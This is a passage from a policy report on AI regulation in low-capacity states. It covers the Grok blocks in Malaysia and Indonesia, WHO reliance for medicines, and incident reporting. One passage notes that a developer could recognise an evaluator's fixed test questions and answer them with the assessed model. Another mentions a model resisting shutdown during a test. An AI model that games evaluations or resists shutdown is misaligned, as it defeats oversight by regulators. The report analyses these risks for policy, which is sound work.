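| Malaysia | Notice, 3 January | Access cut for 12 days | X's confirmation of new safeguards |
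| United Kingdom | Investigation, 12 January | None | Case narrowed on 14 October and still open |
| European Union | Investigation, 26 January | None | No decision by 3 December |

Part of the delay is deliberate. Ofcom can't block a service itself and has to persuade a court that a block is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. In February, Ofcom (2026) said that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression, and that a fair process helps its decisions to "stick". The Malaysian and Indonesian authorities restricted Grok first and left the legal arguments for later.

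British law also covered Grok poorly. The Online Safety Act regulates pornography, search services, and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom could therefore investigate images that people spread on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography, so Sun (2026) goes too far in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* by writing that Ofcom found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction.

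Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information, and its researchers planned to test X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. The investigation found that age-restricted pornography on X was sometimes visible to accounts that had not proved the user's age, a flaw that a block could not have revealed. X fixed it at once, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The flaw had no direct connection to the Grok images.

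The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform, as the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the duties at issue. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission previously investigated X for two years before fining it 120 million euros over matters such as its blue checkmarks. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. X is contesting the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

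British and European users got some protection sooner, because the editing limit applied everywhere and the limit on new images also covered the UK. It is hard to say whose action prompted these limits. X announced them three days after Malaysia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its case. California announced an investigation the same day, according to the Associated Press's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

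### Why blocking takes so little capacity

A block lets the state skip most of the enforcement chain. Officials learned of the breach from public posts and could check it by typing a request into Grok, so they did not need logs, source code or a witness from inside xAI. The order went to internet providers, which depend on local licences, as MTN does in Nigeria, and have little reason to refuse. The state had no fine to collect, so it did not need to find any of xAI's property.

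Blocking also changes who gains from delay. Meta kept its money while the Nigerian cases continued, whereas a blocked company loses users from the first day and must ask the regulator to restore access. Even a rich state can find blocking easier than fining. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and fined its developer, OpenAI, 15 million euros in December 2024. According to Sun, a court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. Sun lists "Bans move faster than fines" among ten patterns drawn from a worldwide tracker of AI regulation.

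Blocking Grok probably carried little political risk as well. Nigerian officials had to consider tens of millions of people who would have been angry to lose Facebook. Indonesians and Malaysians who lost Grok could use other chatbots, and X itself stayed online.

### What the blocks missed

The blocks also had a large gap because they left X online. TRP's *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026) tested the Malaysian block and found that Grok still answered inside X, both in the mobile app and in a browser. Nusantara Notes' *Grok blocked* (2026) reports that Grok also remained usable within X in Indonesia. The blocks shut Grok's separate website and app, which put pressure on xAI, but the harm was most visible on X, where people had been posting the images that caused the outcry.

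An internet provider can block Grok's own website, but it can't separate Grok's answers inside X from the rest of X's encrypted traffic. To stop those answers, the authorities would have had to block all of X or persuade X to switch the feature off.

Users could also get round the block on the website. Internet providers often block a site through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a site's name into the numerical address that a computer needs. The provider's DNS server withholds the address or gives a false one, but a customer who uses another company's DNS server still gets the right one. TRP thought that Google's or Cloudflare's would probably work. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, worked too. Malaysia had earlier planned to make providers intercept and redirect DNS requests sent to other companies' servers, but the Internet Society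 criticised the plan as too broad and invasive, and the government suspended it. A tighter block would therefore have required more surveillance of everyone's internet use.

A block can still make a company negotiate even if some users get around it with a VPN, because most customers won't bother. It protects victims less, since one determined user can make and spread an image.

### The cost to users and to free speech

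By 22 January the MCMC had recorded 17 reports or complaints about Grok, including one it filed itself. The figure surely understates the harm, because many victims never learn that an image exists. But the restriction applied to every Malaysian who used the Grok app, including those who wanted a translation or help with homework. A fine or an order to remove one feature would not have affected those users.

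Blocking requires little proof, which makes it convenient for weak regulators but also for censors. Indonesia's regulation gives the government broad authority over platforms that fail to moderate "prohibited content", as ANTARA noted, and the government has a large say in what that means. In November 2025 Singapore issued an order that was technically much the same as the one against Grok, directing its regulator to have internet providers block the news site MalaysiaNow. The site had refused to publish a correction to an article that the government called false, according to the country's digital ministry, MDDI (2025).

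The MCMC used its power with some restraint. It gave notice twice, published its reasons, stated what would end the restriction and ended it after 12 days. A law could require these steps for every block, along with an expiry date and a quick review by a judge. These safeguards don't require technical staff, but they do require courts willing to rule against the government.

### Hidden dangers and downloaded models

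A regulator needs evidence both to block a service and to lift the block. With Grok, regulators could get it each time by typing a few requests. Those tests could not show them how xAI had trained the model or how seriously the company took safety. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, which blocking the service would not have revealed.

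The regulator would not know when to act against a danger that leaves no public trace. If a model were unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, for example, the regulator might see no sign of it until an attack. It would need test results from the developer or a foreign institute, both to detect the danger and to judge whether a promised fix had worked. A block would also do little to protect the hospitals, because an attacker could use the model from another country.

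A government can block Grok only because each request has to travel to the company's servers. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine once downloaded, so there is no traffic to block. The government can block the download page, but that affects only later visitors, and people who already have the file can copy it for others. The developer can't recall or repair those copies either.

### Does the size of the market explain X's response?

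Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, linked the duty to obey local law to the "traffic and profits" that platforms take from the country, VOI reported in February. Indonesia has about 280 million people, so the argument has some force. But Malaysia, with about 35 million, secured a meeting with X and received its assurances more than a week before Indonesia restored access. Brazil, with over 200 million, did not block Grok. Its authorities sent X joint recommendations and concluded in February that the company's corrections were insufficient, according to Sun. Brazil may have asked for more than Malaysia did, or checked more carefully.

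Market size probably matters most for the first country to demand a restriction. Suppose a filter costs $1 million to build and $5,000 to extend to another country. A country where the company earns $20,000 a year could never have made it build the filter, but can reasonably expect the company to extend it. X has promised to restrict images wherever they are illegal, which would extend the restrictions to such countries whether or not they blocked Grok. A small country that wants something no large market has demanded is in a much weaker position.

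Australia, which has fewer people than Malaysia, got a different result with a similar kind of service. In June 2026 its online safety regulator reported that another three AI "nudifying" services had withdrawn from the country under regulatory pressure, Sun writes. xAI could remove one feature and keep its customers, but a service that only makes nude images of people has little else to sell. Australia is also rich and has an experienced regulator. The Philippines, with more than 100 million people, also blocked Grok, according to AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

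None of these cases shows how xAI would respond to an order from a small, poor country such as Lesotho. It might well ignore the order. Blocking Grok would still keep the app from residents who did not look for a way round the block, which is more than Lesotho could expect a fine to achieve.

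## Medicines: benchmarking regulators and relying on foreign assessments

A regulator that can't test a product itself can use another regulator's findings. Medicines regulators call this reliance, and small countries depend on it because assessing a new drug takes chemists, doctors, factory inspectors and a laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO) built much of the system. It scores national regulators, which helps others decide whose work to trust, and assesses some products itself.

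### How WHO scores a regulator

WHO began assessing vaccine regulators in 1997 and later merged several checklists into one, the Global Benchmarking Tool. Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues (2020), in *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool*, explain how it works; several of them helped to run it at WHO. Its 268 sub-indicators cover the national system as a whole and eight functions:

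- registering products for sale;
- monitoring side effects;
- watching the market for bad products;
- licensing manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies;
- inspecting them;
- testing products in a laboratory;
- overseeing clinical trials;
- releasing batches of vaccines.

Under the manual (WHO, 2023), assessors score each sub-indicator 0 if there is no evidence of implementation, 0.25 if work has started, 0.75 if the practice is in place but new, and 1 if the regulator has followed it consistently over time. A law that took effect last month can't earn full marks, which makes it harder for a country to score well by copying the form of a regulator.

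The scores determine a maturity level from 1 to 4. At level 1, only some elements of a regulatory system exist. At level 2, the regulator partly performs its essential functions. At level 3, the system is "stable, well-functioning and integrated", and level 4 adds advanced performance and continuous improvement. To reach level 3, a function must meet every sub-indicator from the two lower levels and 90 percent of those at level 3, and have a plan to meet the rest within a year.

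A country's overall level is that of its weakest function, so a regulator that registers and inspects at level 3 but tests medicines at level 2 is rated level 2. The rule is sensible because a failure in one function can ruin an enforcement case. Good inspectors are of little use, for example, if no laboratory can confirm what they suspect.

The country first requests a formal assessment. Its regulator then scores itself and uploads its evidence, which WHO checks. A team of WHO staff and experts from other countries' regulators visits, and the country may ask WHO to replace an outside expert if it can justify the request. The regulator then receives a development plan for closing the gaps. WHO first formally evaluated Tanzania's regulator in the first half of 2018, required a number of changes and confirmed that December that it had reached level 3.

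The tool mostly covers laws, resources, procedures and outputs. Assessors judge the staff's skill indirectly or by accompanying them on an inspection. Under the manual, assessors check that a regulator is independent of manufacturers by reviewing organisation charts and documents that define each body's mission. These documents would show if a regulator also runs a vaccine factory, as some once did, but would not reveal that an inspector takes bribes.

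### Which countries have reached level 3

By December 2025, 62 of WHO's 194 member states had a regulator at level 3 or above, or on one of WHO's lists of trusted authorities, leaving 132 (68 percent) without one, according to WHO's annual report *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues had earlier counted 50 countries at level 3 or 4, 45 at level 2 and 99 at level 1. WHO had estimated some of those earlier levels from older assessments, so the increase from 50 to 62 is approximate.

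The 62 countries met different standards. WHO had benchmarked 19 of them at level 3 or 4. Thirty-eight, including some of those 19, had a "WHO Listed Authority", a status that also requires an evaluation of how the regulator performs. Devex reported that the total also includes countries on a transitional list, which have until 31 March 2027 to complete that evaluation. Listing replaces an older label, "stringent regulatory authority", which depended on membership of an international standards body. Member states had asked for an alternative based on evaluation, according to WHO (2024).

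Kazakhstan reached level 3 in April 2026, the first country in Central Asia to do so (WHO (2026)). Mozambique followed in August. It was the tenth in Africa, after Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). Tanzania was the first of the ten, in 2018.

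A regulator's level applies only to certain products. Mozambique's covers medicines and imported vaccines. South Africa's covers vaccines in a country that produces them, and WHO confirmed it again in August 2026, according to the South African regulator, SAHPRA (2026). India's level 3 is for vaccines, so it gave other countries no assurance about Indian cough syrup.

WHO accepts that level 3 may be unrealistic for some countries with few resources. It advises them to concentrate on a few functions, such as registration, licensing, side-effect monitoring and market surveillance, and to rely extensively on others to assure product quality and safety. Kenya's AI bill took the opposite approach and would have given a new office about 15 functions at once.

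### Four ways to use someone else's assessment

A regulator that practises reliance gives significant weight to another body's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it.

The oldest route is prequalification, in which WHO assesses the product. A manufacturer applies, WHO's experts review the evidence on quality, safety and efficacy, and inspectors check the factory. WHO carried out 186 inspections in 2025, 135 of them on site. It cannot fine a manufacturer that fails. Its leverage comes from the Global Fund, the vaccine alliance Gavi, UNICEF and other buyers, which together spend billions of dollars a year on medical products and use WHO's assessments to choose them. WHO also relies on other regulators' assessments. WHO (2025) sets out prequalification pathways for products that a listed authority or a regulator at level 3 or 4 has already approved.

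A medicine listed by WHO still needs approval from a country's regulator before it can be sold there. The collaborative registration procedure, which began in 2013, speeds up that approval. The manufacturer agrees to let WHO share its confidential reports with the national regulator. The regulator confirms that the product is the same as the one WHO assessed, considers any local differences and aims to decide within 90 days. A parallel version uses reports from a trusted national authority instead of WHO's.

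Neighbouring countries can also pool their experts in regional joint reviews. Assessors from several regulators examine an application together and recommend whether to register the product, but each country still handles registration itself. The African Union founded the African Medicines Agency in 2019, partly to coordinate such programmes. In 2025, WHO was still helping to prepare the agency to take over the programmes' technical committees.

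| Route | Who assesses the product | Scale by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prequalification | WHO | Nearly 1,750 products, including emergency listings |
| Collaborative registration | WHO or a trusted national authority | 1,712 national registrations, 198 of them in 2025 |
| Southern African joint reviews | Assessors from member countries | 211 products recommended since 2013 |
| East African joint reviews | Assessors from member countries | 158 products recommended since 2015 |
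| Continental pilot for the African Medicines Agency | A pool of African assessors | 12 products recommended |

Countries that share an assessor avoid paying for their own, but a cut to the shared assessor's budget can affect them all. WHO's regulation department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025, after donors reduced their aid.

### Faster approvals, and some evidence on quality

In November 2025, Zambia approved lenacapavir, a new drug that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days of review. Zimbabwe took 18, and the first vaccine to go through a revived version of the collaborative procedure took 23. These cases show how fast reliance can be, but they may not be typical, because WHO presents them as successes and lenacapavir had unusual international support. WHO also reports that when regulators in pilot projects used reliance, they approved most changes to existing products within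 six months, rather than the usual several years.

Few products have benefited from the collaborative procedure so far. In 2025 it produced 156 registrations of medicines and vaccines, an average of just over two for each of the 69 national regulators and one regional body in its main branch.

Speed would not be worthwhile if it let in bad medicines. The best evidence on this point is from an old WHO survey, published in 2011, of antimalarial drugs in six African countries. More than a quarter of the samples failed laboratory tests, but fewer than 4 percent of the prequalified ones did. Some of that difference probably comes from the manufacturers, since a careless company is unlikely to apply for prequalification. The cause hardly matters to a purchasing agency, which can still use the listing to identify the safer product.

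WHO estimates that one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries may be substandard or falsified. A substandard medicine comes from an authorised manufacturer but fails its quality standards, while a falsified one misrepresents its identity, composition or source. The estimate comes from a 2017 WHO review that pooled 100 published studies covering about 48,000 samples, of which 10.5 percent failed. The studies used different tests, many covered only antimalarials or antibiotics, and some did not sample at random, so the true share could be well above or below a tenth. It also varies between countries and drugs.

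Incident reports can't settle the matter. WHO received about 1,030 reports of suspect products in 2025, but it warns that the number reflects how well countries look for such products rather than how many there are.

### Contaminated syrups in The Gambia and India

In July 2022, doctors in The Gambia noticed a cluster of small children with kidney failure. On 5 October, WHO issued an alert about four cough and cold syrups from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in the Indian state of Haryana, and linked them to 66 deaths. The final count was about 70. Laboratories had found two toxic industrial solvents, diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, in the syrups. These solvents can enter a syrup when its propylene glycol, a common and much safer ingredient, is contaminated.

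The test for these solvents is routine, but The Gambia had no laboratory that could test medicines, so it had to send samples abroad. More than two months passed between the first signs of trouble and WHO's alert. Prequalification did not protect patients, because for medicines it concentrates on priorities such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. A private importer had bought these syrups on the ordinary market.

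India had laboratories and inspectors. State authorities license most of its drug factories, and Haryana had allowed Maiden to make the four syrups for export only. Inspectors who visited after the alert reported 12 breaches of manufacturing rules, including the company's failure to test its propylene glycol for the two solvents. The state stopped production.

But in December 2022, India's national drug regulator told WHO that samples of the same syrups had passed its tests, and Maiden denied wrongdoing. WHO's account is more convincing, because its results came from syrup collected in The Gambia, whereas the Indian samples came from stock the company had kept. An investigation by Gambian health officials and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also concluded that contaminated medicine had probably caused the deaths.

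After the alert, India's health ministry said that importing countries customarily test such products before releasing them for use. The Gambia could not test them. Each country had relied on someone else to run the decisive test. Only one company could have run it cheaply, by testing the ingredient before it went into thousands of bottles, and it had not.

Both governments then closed part of the gap. From June 2023, India required exporters of cough syrup to obtain a certificate from an approved laboratory before shipment. From July, The Gambia required a private company in India to inspect and test Indian medicines before they left the country. This gave the Gambian regulator test results even though it had no laboratory of its own. India also tightened its factory standards but gave many smaller manufacturers until the end of 2025 to comply.

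The export rule did not cover syrup sold within India. In September and October 2025, at least 20 children died in the state of Madhya Pradesh after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup that Sresan Pharmaceutical had made in Tamil Nadu. Within days of being asked, a government laboratory in Tamil Nadu found that the syrup was 48.6 percent diethylene glycol, nearly 500 times the limit of 0.1 percent. India could detect the poison, but no rule had required anyone to test that batch for it before it was sold.

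WHO has since offered regulators new training in detecting the two solvents in high-risk ingredients.

### A trusted assessor for AI

Reliance suits general-purpose AI models because one model may be used in thousands of products, so one good assessment could serve regulators in many countries. It makes sense to test propylene glycol before it goes into bottles of medicine for the same reason.

To rely on foreign assessments of AI, a government first needs an assessor it has reason to trust. AI has no counterpart to WHO's list of authorities, so the government would have to choose the assessor itself. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, although it is short of staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience of testing, but it sees only the models that companies submit. A developer's own safety report is free but, like Maiden's own quality records, would do little to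 reassure a sceptical regulator.

The home state may be the wrong assessor, even though it is the obvious choice. Haryana licensed syrups that were only for export. The United States or China could likewise examine a model for threats to its own security and ignore the model's effects on elections or hospitals elsewhere. WHO's benchmarking partly addresses this problem, because outside experts check the regulator before anyone relies on it. A group of AI regulators could do the same for evaluators, checking whether each one is independent of developers, keeps records that others can review, and finds faults that the reviewers have planted in a test model. The last check would measure skill more directly than most of WHO's sub-indicators do.

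The regulator also needs the full assessment. Drug manufacturers consent to sharing assessments because they want access to another market. An AI law could use the same motive and require developers to hand over any assessment they have given to a listed foreign authority. A small country has little chance of forcing a developer to run new tests, but copying an existing report takes the company almost no effort. The developer may object that the report contains trade secrets or instructions useful to attackers. Illinois has already accepted a version of that objection and will receive only a redacted audit report. Regulators would have to offer secure storage and accept some redactions, and a country that has leaked such documents would probably receive less.

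### A stable product, and proof that it is the same one

An approved tablet should have the same composition a year later, but a company can change an AI system overnight. xAI, for example, restricted Grok's image tools twice within a week in January 2026. Medicines regulators allow changes after approval, but manufacturers must report them, and important changes need a new decision. A similar system for AI would need a list of changes that trigger new tests. The list could include a new or retrained model, access to new tools such as a web browser, and the removal of a safety filter, but not a spelling correction in a menu. It would have to be short enough for the foreign assessor to keep up, while still covering the changes that would make an earlier assessment out of date.

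A regulator that relies on a report must also know that the product on its market is the one assessed in the report. The difficulty depends on how the developer supplies the model.

It is easy to check whether a copy of an open-weight model is the version that was assessed. The assessor publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file, and anyone with a copy can compute the code again. If even one parameter has changed, the codes will differ. But a hospital that retrains the model on its own records will have a different file, and the original assessment covers only the model before retraining. The hash also doesn't cover the instructions and filters that a company adds around the model.

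When a model runs on the developer's servers, the regulator never sees the model file. It could send the service the same fixed set of questions the assessor used and compare the answers. A large difference would justify an inquiry, but similar answers would not prove that the models are identical, and a dishonest company that recognised the questions could use the assessed version to answer them. Stronger proof would require a signed statement from the developer, with a penalty for lying, or an inspector with access to the servers. Only the foreign assessor is likely to have that access, so the relying country should ask it to repeat the check from time to time and report the result.

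### Local checks

A medicine works much the same way in most people, although heat and humidity can spoil it and some groups of patients react differently. An AI model's behaviour can depend much more on where people use it. A European evaluator may have tested a chatbot thoroughly in English and French, but not on the questions that parents in northern Nigeria might ask in Hausa about a child's fever.

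Local staff can do some of this testing cheaply. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to 2 percent of such questions. The chance that *n* randomly chosen questions reveal at least one dangerous answer is

1 − 0.98^*n*

The chance is 64 percent with 50 questions and 95 percent with 150. A few nurses who speak Hausa could write the questions and judge the answers within days, without access to the model's parameters. They would need to draw the questions from real use, because easy ones would make the model look safer than it is.

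The same method is impractical for rare failures. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions, the nurses would need to ask about 30,000 questions for the same 95 percent chance of seeing one. They also could not test whether the model can help someone build a weapon, because that test takes specialists and, in some cases, secret information. The foreign assessor should keep running those tests, while the local regulator looks for common failures in its own languages, clinics and schools. Their agreement should state who runs each test, so that neither assumes, as India and The Gambia did, that the other has done it.

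## Incident reporting: drug side effects and AI failures

Clinical trials are too small and too short to find every side effect of a drug, so medicines regulators keep collecting reports after the drug goes on sale. In 1968, a few years after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, WHO started a programme to pool these reports across countries. AI has no equivalent programme, and many countries do not require anyone to report AI failures.

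### From the clinic to the global database

A nurse who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can report it to the national monitoring centre, which is often part of the medicines regulator. Patients and drug companies can report too. The form has fields for the patient's age and sex, the drug, the reaction and the relevant dates. The national centre reviews the report and sends it to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, as *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* describes. The Uppsala centre, a non-profit foundation with about 200 staff, adds it to VigiBase, WHO's global database. VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026).

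One report proves little, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Analysts look for a reaction that turns up unusually often with one drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose VigiBase held 1,000 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them (2 percent) mentioned high blood sugar. If 0.5 percent of the reports about other drugs mentioned it, the ratio of the two percentages would be 4. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a statistical signal when there are at least five such reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval is above 1. Here the lower end would be about 2.6, so this would count as a signal. A signal is a reason to examine the cases, but it doesn't prove that the drug is to blame.

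If a small country had 50 reports about the same drug, only one would be expected to mention high blood sugar, and analysts could not distinguish it from chance. Twenty such countries would together have about 20 reports of high blood sugar. Analysts can use the ratio without knowing how many people took the drug. It still works when doctors report few reactions, as long as they underreport all kinds about equally.

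### Report rates are a poor measure of harm

Between 2000 and 2009, rich countries sent 3 to 613 reports of suspected drug side effects per million people a year, while the poorest sent 0 to 21. Dhakal (2025), in *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, found a similar pattern for 2010 to 2022, with reporting rates rising with income, education and life expectancy.

Harm from drugs does not follow the same pattern. In hospital studies that Dhakal cites, drug reactions caused a median of 5.5 percent of admissions in developing countries and 6.3 percent in developed ones. *Barriers and enablers of adverse drug event reporting in South Africa* cites an estimate that medication injures patients in low-income countries at least twice as often as in high-income ones. The two comparisons measure different things, and the hospital studies vary widely, but neither suggests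 that such harm is far rarer in poor countries.

Saudi Arabia shows how much reporting effort can matter within one country. In the second quarter of 2026, the Asir region had 492 reports of drug side effects per 100,000 people and Jazan had 0.06, according to the Saudi regulator, SFDA (2026). Drugs can't be 8,000 times as dangerous in one region as in another. Nearly all of Asir's 10,949 reports concerned minor reactions, and only three were serious.

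Africa's share of the global total has grown slowly. It was 0.88 percent in 2015 and 1.1 percent in 2023, according to Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*. By the end of 2025 it was 1.6 percent, leaving out reports about COVID-19 vaccines. (These figures are for WHO's African Region, which excludes Egypt and some other countries.)

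### What raised reporting in poorer countries

The best evidence comes from *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda* (Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at 367 Ugandan health facilities that treated people with HIV. Pharmacists trained staff at every facility to report side effects on paper and online, and sent them reminders for six months. At 184 of the facilities, they also introduced a smartphone app for reporting.

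Facilities with the app sent 10.6 reports per 100,000 patient-months, compared with 5.9 at the others. After statistical adjustment, the app raised the rate by a factor of 1.73, and the effect was still present after two years. Reporting rates for serious reactions did not clearly differ between the two groups. Kiguba and colleagues suggest that staff tend to report serious reactions regardless of the method available. More than half of the facilities sent no reports in about three years, even though all had received training. Many reports of serious reactions lacked details analysts need, such as the date the reaction began.

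Training can have a larger effect, but it may not last. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a medical centre where lectures, posters and reminders raised reporting to 74 times the level at two comparison centres, before it gradually declined. National reporting can also rise substantially. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Ghana went from 13 reports per million people in 2012 to 126 in 2018. The Egyptian Drug Authority reports that Egypt's annual total tripled between 2021 and 2025. Neither figure shows which measure caused the increase.

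Collecting reports is also easier than analysing them. Menang and colleagues surveyed 50 specialists in 34 low- and middle-income countries. All 50 said their country had a working procedure for collecting reports, but only 27 said it had one for detecting signs of possible safety problems, and only 14 said it had one for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks. Half did not know what share of the reports their country had analysed. Most safety decisions in these countries copied those of richer ones.

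Local analysis can still find side effects that rich countries miss. Eritrea published a signal about movement disorders in children and young adults who had taken a malaria drug. Uganda published one linking the HIV drug dolutegravir to high blood sugar, which accounted for 239 of the 600 serious dolutegravir reports in the trial. Regulators in countries with little malaria or HIV would have had few such patients to learn from.

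### Four parts of a reporting duty

Schwab and colleagues divide a duty to report AI incidents into four parts: an addressee, who receives the report; a trigger, the event that makes it due; a period in which to send it; and a consequence for not sending it. Three rules show how differently governments fill these in:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | India's cyber-incident rule | South Korea's financial guidance |
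|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | National authorities or, for some providers, the EU's AI Office | CERT-In, the national computer emergency team | The financial supervisor |
| Trigger | A serious incident | A cyber incident, including one where the attacker used AI | An AI incident that could endanger the financial system, or the prospect of one |
| Period | A fixed schedule that depends on severity | Six hours | "Immediately", with no fixed limit |
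| Consequence | Fines | None stated in the AI guidelines | None, since the guidance is voluntary |

Article 73 is the only one of the three that has all four parts, and the only one that applies to the AI system's provider. India added AI-assisted attacks to an existing six-hour reporting duty, which may carry its own penalties. South Korea's guidance covers only financial companies, and the country's AI Act has no reporting channel. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a draft notice that might add one for the largest models.

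A reporting duty is easier to enforce when it sets a fixed deadline, because the regulator can compare two dates, much as Nigeria's telecoms regulator could count unregistered SIM cards. Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can breach a duty that has no stated period. That is slightly too strong, because a court could find that a company that stayed silent for a year had not reported "immediately", but the regulator would have to argue that the report was late. Even with a fixed deadline, the company could dispute when it learned of the incident.

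### Few duties, and fewer consequences

The researchers found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report. Of the other eight, three carry EU fines and two, both Brazilian, lead to corrective orders. Under one Indian rule, an online platform that fails to report loses its legal protection from liability for what users post. The remaining two, also Indian, avoid punishment in order to encourage reports.

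Nine of the 27 provisions are addressed to providers. By the researchers' count, three of those are binding and in force, all in EU law. One of the three, the duty for models with systemic risk, requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. Another eight provisions give the task to public authorities, but six of those only provide for a system that does not operate yet. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Nigeria and South Africa, have no duty of any kind to report AI incidents.

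The finding that no provider outside the EU has a binding duty to report incidents applies only to the sample. Vietnam and Illinois, which were not sampled, have both enacted such a duty.

None of the 27 requires anyone to report a near miss, a failure that almost caused serious harm. South Korea's guidance comes closest, because under it a financial company should report an incident it fears may happen.

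### Africa's share of recorded AI incidents

Without official reports, researchers rely on public databases of AI incidents. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) calculated that Africa accounted for an average of about 1.3 percent of incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2 percent in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. More than 1.5 billion people live in Africa, about 18 percent of the world's population. Africa's number of recorded incidents per person is therefore about a fourteenth of the world average in the OECD's monitor and less than a quarter in the AI Incident Database.

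Some of the gap may be real, since people who use AI less have fewer chances to be harmed by it. But both databases depend on incidents that somebody made public. Most of the African cases in them are deepfakes, scams and similar abuses, which the victim or a journalist can see. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) lists harms that are much harder to notice, such as a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers. It also mentions a UN scientific panel's finding that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

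Hospital studies measured harm from medicines separately from incident reports, so researchers know that few reports don't mean few injuries. Nobody has a similar measure for AI in Africa, so the size of the undercount is unknown. Local nurses could test a random sample of a chatbot's answers, which would give a health ministry a first estimate that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain.

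### Existing channels or a new one

A country can add AI incidents to the reports that its cyber, financial, health or data protection authorities already receive, or it can create a separate channel. An existing authority knows the firms, has staff who read reports and often has the power to act on them. Some financial regulators already make firms group related incidents to find a common cause, which no AI rule in the mapping requires.

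The drawback of using an existing reporting channel is that it still covers only the incidents it was designed for. If a model wrongly denies loans to thousands of people but leaks no data, causes no outage and moves no suspicious money, a bank may have nothing to report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has a partial remedy. It tells firms to file a report when suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, so staff can later pick out the AI cases.

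A state with little capacity would do better to start by adapting existing forms. Each form would need a question about whether AI played a part and, if so, which model and version. Often no regulator takes reports of failures in hiring, schools or welfare offices, so one existing body, perhaps the data protection authority, would have to accept whatever the others don't cover. A new AI office could do this too, but it would have to make itself known to every clinic and bank before it received many reports. The Ugandan facilities show how hard that is even with training, an established national centre and a familiar subject.

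A separate reporting channel makes more sense for frontier developers. There are few of them, and a cyber or health authority would not know what to ask about a model that had resisted shutdown during a test. But most countries with weak regulators have no frontier developers they could require to report, so they would depend on the developers' home states to share the reports they received.

### Penalties and no-blame reporting

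A company that reports a failure risks bad publicity, lawsuits and an investigation. If it considers only money, it reports when the expected cost of those risks is lower than the expected fine for hiding the failure. Suppose reporting costs $200,000 and the regulator has a 5 percent chance of discovering a hidden failure and collecting the fine. The fine must then exceed $4 million, about 100 times the maximum in Kenya's AI bill. A weak regulator can't quickly raise the fine or its chance of collecting it, but it can make reporting cheaper by keeping reports confidential and promising not to punish companies for failures they report in good faith. If that cut the cost to $20,000, a fine of just over $400,000 would be enough.

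Evidence from medicine supports making reporting safer and easier. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a 2026 review, found that fear of blame and legal trouble deterred staff from reporting in both rich and poor countries, while a lack of forms and computers was a problem mainly in poorer ones. It recommends a non-punitive approach with feedback to those who report. However, the review collects the reasons staff give for not reporting and does not measure how many more reports a no-blame rule would bring.

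The case for penalty-free reporting is also weaker for companies than for nurses. A nurse gains little by hiding a side effect of someone else's product, but a developer may save a lot of money by hiding a fault in its own. India's plan for an AI incident database without penalties could therefore attract reports from users and hospitals but none from developers. Under a sensible compromise, the regulator would protect anyone who reports on time and fine companies that conceal an incident, while victims would remain free to sue. The regulator could then use reports from hospitals and users to catch developers that failed to report.

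### Failures that show only across countries

Suppose a chatbot gives parents the wrong dose of a common medicine in one of its less-used languages, and twenty countries each receive one report. Each country's authority would see an isolated mistake. If a drug had caused the harm, VigiBase would bring the twenty reports together. The EU also pools its members' drug reports in a database, EudraVigilance, and a single committee assesses signs of possible safety problems, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

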